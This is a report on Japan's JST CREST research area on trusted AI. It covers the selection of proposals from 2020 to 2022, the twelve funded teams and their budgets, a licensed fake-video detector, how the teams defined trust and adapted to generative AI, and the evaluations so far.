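JST set up Aizawa's area in April 2020, and researchers then had ten weeks to apply to join it. According to JST's *Fiscal Year 2020 Call for Research Proposals* (2020), the deadline was noon on 23 June, and all briefings took place online. Two more calls followed, in 2021 and 2022. The guidelines for the first call no longer seem to be available online, but those for the second and third are. Aizawa's February 2025 report covers the selection policy and results of all three rounds.

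### The example topics

In its 2021 guidelines, JST listed nine examples of suitable research under the area's three pillars and also invited proposals on other subjects. The 2022 guidelines have the same list.

| Pillar | Example topics |
|---|---|
| New AI technology | Combining deep learning with reasoning and planning; AI that learns from contact with the real world, without masses of training data; new principles based on the brain and cognitive development |
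| Reliable and safe AI systems | AI that can explain the grounds for its judgements; processing data to augment it, remove bias or anonymise it; AI that copes with unforeseen cases and changing conditions; safety and quality assurance for whole systems |
| Reliable data and human decisions | Detecting and dealing with faked or altered data; helping people decide or agree quickly, on their own initiative and with conviction |

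JST added one topic to the ministry's list, data processing. This gave researchers working on bias a natural topic to apply under, but it had little visible effect on what JST funded. When Aizawa matched the topics to the funded teams in 2025, she named six teams under explanation but only one under data processing, and that team works on fake media. Her list understates the work on fairness, though. For example, a University of Tokyo team studies fair ways to train one model on data held by many users.

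### Three tests for applicants

Aizawa set three conditions of her own, on top of the criteria that apply to every CREST area.

JST allocated each team's budget for five years at the outset, to give projects stability, and did not use a "stage gate", a review at which a funder stops projects that have fallen behind. In return, applicants had to set out clear milestones up to their mid-term evaluation. Under the guidelines, they were to state a goal for the end of the project and milestones for the third year, both as specifically as possible.

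In her slides for the 2021 call, Aizawa also told applicants to state on the first page of the proposal how they defined trustworthiness and would evaluate it, who would use the results and how, and why their team was the best one for the job. She presented this as a supplement to the guidelines, which asked about impact but did not ask for a definition. A year later, she asked applicants to consider what requirements a "trusted" system must meet, how to assess them, and whether many people would accept the answer. She warned that almost any research in informatics could fall within the area's scope, but that being good research was not enough.

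The third condition was that teams include, where the project needed them, researchers in ethics, law, philosophy and other humanities and social sciences, as well as people from the industries that would use the AI. The first teams met this condition unevenly. JST's *Trusted quality AI systems*, a page on the five projects of 2020, lists a professor from a humanities school in one team, a specialist in the ethics of technology in another and a research director from Sony's computer science laboratory in a third. Both lead collaborators of the medical team came from the leader's university, and no team had a lead collaborator from a law faculty.

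The area's legal knowledge came more from its advisers, who helped Aizawa select the teams and later evaluated them. Masaki Fukuda of Osaka University is an expert in information law, and Yuko Murakami of Rikkyo University works on the philosophy of information. The other ten covered fields such as machine learning, computer vision, cryptography, software engineering and robotics. One of them, Yukari Tsuji, came from a company in the telecommunications group NTT.

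### Selection in three rounds

| Year | Applications | Interviewed | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 12 | 5 | 12% |
| 2021 | 49 | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 2022 | 38 | 9 | 3 | 8% |
| Total | 128 | 31 | 12 | 9% |

The overall acceptance rate was about the same as for CREST as a whole in 2020. Most proposals were rejected in the written review, and more than a third of the teams interviewed were funded. From the second round on, Aizawa also considered the balance between the three pillars and between theory and practical systems, so a strong proposal could be rejected because the area already had a similar project.

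In 2021 and 2022, the call was also open to joint Japanese and French teams under an arrangement with France's national research agency, ANR. Each team's Japanese and French leaders wrote a single proposal in English and submitted it to both agencies, which reviewed it separately and then decided together. JST judged these proposals alongside the ordinary ones and gave them no advantage. The agencies received eight joint proposals and funded none of them.

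This may not mean much, because only 8 per cent of all applicants succeeded in those two years. At that rate, eight proposals would produce less than one grant on average, even without the second agency's review. The timetable may not have helped either, as in 2022 Aizawa briefed applicants on 27 April, 12 days before the French deadline of 9 May.

### The twelve teams and their money

Each project could receive up to 300 million yen (roughly 2.8 million dollars in 2020), excluding overheads, over about five and a half years. The three cohorts were to start in October 2020, 2021 and 2022 and finish in March 2026, 2027 and 2028. Isao Echizen, who leads one of the first teams, gives December 2020 as his project's start date in his 2024 slides, so at least part of the first cohort seems to have started late.

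The table gives each leader's institution at the time of selection and the project's total funding as of November 2024, including planned spending.

| Start | Leader | Subject | Million yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Takayuki Ito, Kyoto University | An online platform where software agents help large groups reach agreement | 387 |
| 2020 | Kentaro Inui, Tohoku University | AI that uses knowledge and reasoning to explain its decisions in language | 304 |
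| 2020 | Isao Echizen, National Institute of Informatics | Detecting fake media and limiting the harm they do | 321 |
| 2020 | Masataka Goto, AIST | Recommendation systems, mainly for music, whose behaviour users can explore and control | 307 |
| 2020 | Kensaku Mori, Nagoya University | Medical AI and robots that show doctors where the AI's judgement is ambiguous | 302 |
| 2021 | Hisashi Kashima, Kyoto University | Systems in which many people and AI solve problems together | 288 |
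| 2021 | Shinya Takamaeda, University of Tokyo | Energy-saving machine learning spread over many devices | 310 |
| 2021 | Ichiro Takeuchi, Nagoya University | Statistical tests for what AI finds in data | 307 |
| 2021 | Seiji Yamada, National Institute of Informatics | Correcting people's excessive or insufficient trust in AI | 308 |
| 2022 | Atsushi Shimada, Kyushu University | Trustworthy analysis of students' learning | 298 |
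| 2022 | Shohei Shimizu, Shiga University | Finding cause and effect in data | 296 |
| 2022 | Mahito Sugiyama, National Institute of Informatics | Machine learning connected to symbolic reasoning | 298 |

Aizawa gives the total as 3,729 million yen, or about 311 million per project. The rounded figures in the table add up to slightly less. Over five and a half years, each project gets about 57 million yen a year for a team of several research groups. The whole area costs less than half the 8 billion yen that MEXT attributed to DARPA's programme on explainable AI.

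The average is above the cap because JST had reserved the right to add money to projects that could use it. Aizawa kept back only 15.92 million yen of her own budget. When teams needed more, she ranked their requests and applied to CREST's budget reviews, which take place about three times a year. Over four years she obtained increases of 111.2 million yen. Eight projects are now over the cap by a total of 146 million yen, so the increases account for most but not all of the excess. Ito's project accounts for 87 million yen of it.

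JST does not appear to have announced a total budget for the area at the launch, and its April 2020 notice gives none. Nobody could have calculated the total from the cap, because the number of projects was not fixed in advance.

### From a ministry target to licensed software

MEXT listed the detection of fakes and tampered data under the third target of its objective. JST made this a topic of the call, worded in the English version as "detecting/treating data falsification, data faking, etc." Echizen applied in the first round and won a grant for a project that led to a product.

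His team works on producing various kinds of fake media, detecting them, making them harmless, and helping people on social networks make decisions despite them. The team produces fakes because a detector needs realistic examples to learn from. One method for making fakes harmless hides information in a video of a face, too faintly for viewers to notice. If someone later replaces the face, the hidden information can be used to restore the original with high accuracy, according to the team's report to JST for fiscal 2024.

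The product, SYNTHETIQ VISION, automatically detects fake videos of faces. By October 2023 the team had secured a basic patent and licensed the program to Japanese companies for a fee. JST's evaluators called the resulting service the first actual service of its kind in Japan.

This is the area's clearest case of research moving from an official target into use, but two things limit what one can infer from it. MEXT noted in the objective that an earlier CREST area was already supporting basic research against fakes, so Japan had some research to build on. JST's evaluations mention the licences, the patent and more than 200 media reports, but they do not give the program's error rate, which a user would need in order to know how far to trust it.

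### Letting each team define trust

In 2020, JST asked each applicant to define trusted AI instead of imposing its own definition. As a result, the twelve projects had very different aims.

Takeuchi's team, for example, looks for statistical guarantees. If an AI picks out the most suspicious part of a brain scan, an ordinary statistical test on that part will exaggerate the evidence, because the AI chose it for looking unusual. The team uses selective inference, which corrects for that choice. Yamada's team focuses on the user. Its system is meant to notice when a doctor reading a chest X-ray relies on the AI too much or too little, and then to give a cue that prompts the doctor to reconsider. Takamaeda's team counts a system as trusted if it protects privacy, benefits its users fairly, adapts to change and uses little energy, though low energy use, while worthwhile, has little to do with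 whether anyone should believe the system's answers.

Some variety was justified. Aizawa argues that the requirements for trustworthiness depend on the application, and one measure is unlikely to suit both a surgical robot and a music service. An official definition might also have excluded good ideas in a field that had not agreed on its terms.

Applicants were supposed to offer a way of evaluating trustworthiness, but this requirement did not fully work. In October 2023, three years into the first projects, JST's evaluators thought well of all five but told Ito to clarify how to evaluate better agreement objectively from the standpoint of trust in AI. They told Mori to consider methods and scales of evaluation and to link showing ambiguity more deliberately to earning trust. The evaluators were Aizawa and her twelve advisers, with nobody from outside, so the criticisms came from people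 who had helped to choose the projects.

A month later, the advisers complained about unclear definitions and proposed that the area decide on its own idea of trusted AI and present it to the teams. Aizawa instead had the teams work it out in the group discussions of 2024. Afterwards she sorted the projects into four groups of three, according to whether they mainly tackle social problems, help people and AI work together, investigate the principles of AI or build infrastructure. The grouping gives a useful overview of the area, but it classifies projects by purpose and does not define trust.

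The discussions had an effect. Aizawa reports that teams that had aimed only to assure a system's quality were starting to make trustworthiness central to their goals. The 2025 reviewers still saw some confusion between the two. They asked the area to explain, whenever it presents a technology to the public, what it means by trust, under what conditions the technology works, how much it can guarantee and what users should be careful about.

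That request would have made a good entry condition, because it lets each team choose its own definition but makes the definitions comparable. The first cohort had less than two years left by the time the teams seriously compared their ideas.

### How generative AI changed the plans

The last teams had barely started when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Aizawa writes that nobody had foreseen such rapid progress when the area began. She asked all teams to check their plans against the latest developments every year, and had the most affected teams revise or extend their work.

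The new language models mostly helped Ito's team, because they made its discussion agents much better at conversation. Kashima's team had planned for people to cooperate with more specialised AI, and it added large language models as a new kind of partner. Inui's team took up a new subject, the models' inner workings. It studies how models store facts, and whether the reasoning a model gives when prompted matches what happens inside it. The second question is important to the team's project on explanation, because if the two do not match, users may learn little from a fluent explanation about how the model reached its answer.

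Researchers nevertheless kept looking for alternatives to pure deep learning. Inui's team is still connecting neural networks to formal logic. Sugiyama's team added logical rules to ready-made object recognition systems for self-driving cars, and took first and third place in a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Both teams are adding reasoning to deep networks rather than replacing them.

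The reviewers approved of the quick changes and urged the teams not to feel bound by their original plans in the second half either. This advice was slightly at odds with the demand for clear milestones at selection. The five-year funding commitment probably helped, because teams could change direction without risking their grants.

### The evaluations so far

In 2025 the reviewers gave an overall rating of "excellent" (優れている), based largely on academic output. They counted 530 international papers, 128 awards and six patent applications, and noted that almost all the teams had published software or data. They also cited practical uses, including Echizen's program, Goto's public music service and Ito's platform, which citizens in Afghanistan had used.

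Ito's team, whose platform is meant to help people agree, has some of the more direct evidence on how people respond to such systems. It ran four experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, each with 20 to 200 participants. In a case study, prejudice and anxiety between ethnic groups fell when a software agent encouraged the discussion and rose when it did not. The study measured how participants felt about each other, but not whether they were right to trust the agent.

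The first five projects were due to end in March 2026. JST does not appear to have published a final evaluation of them, so its October 2023 assessment is the latest for each.
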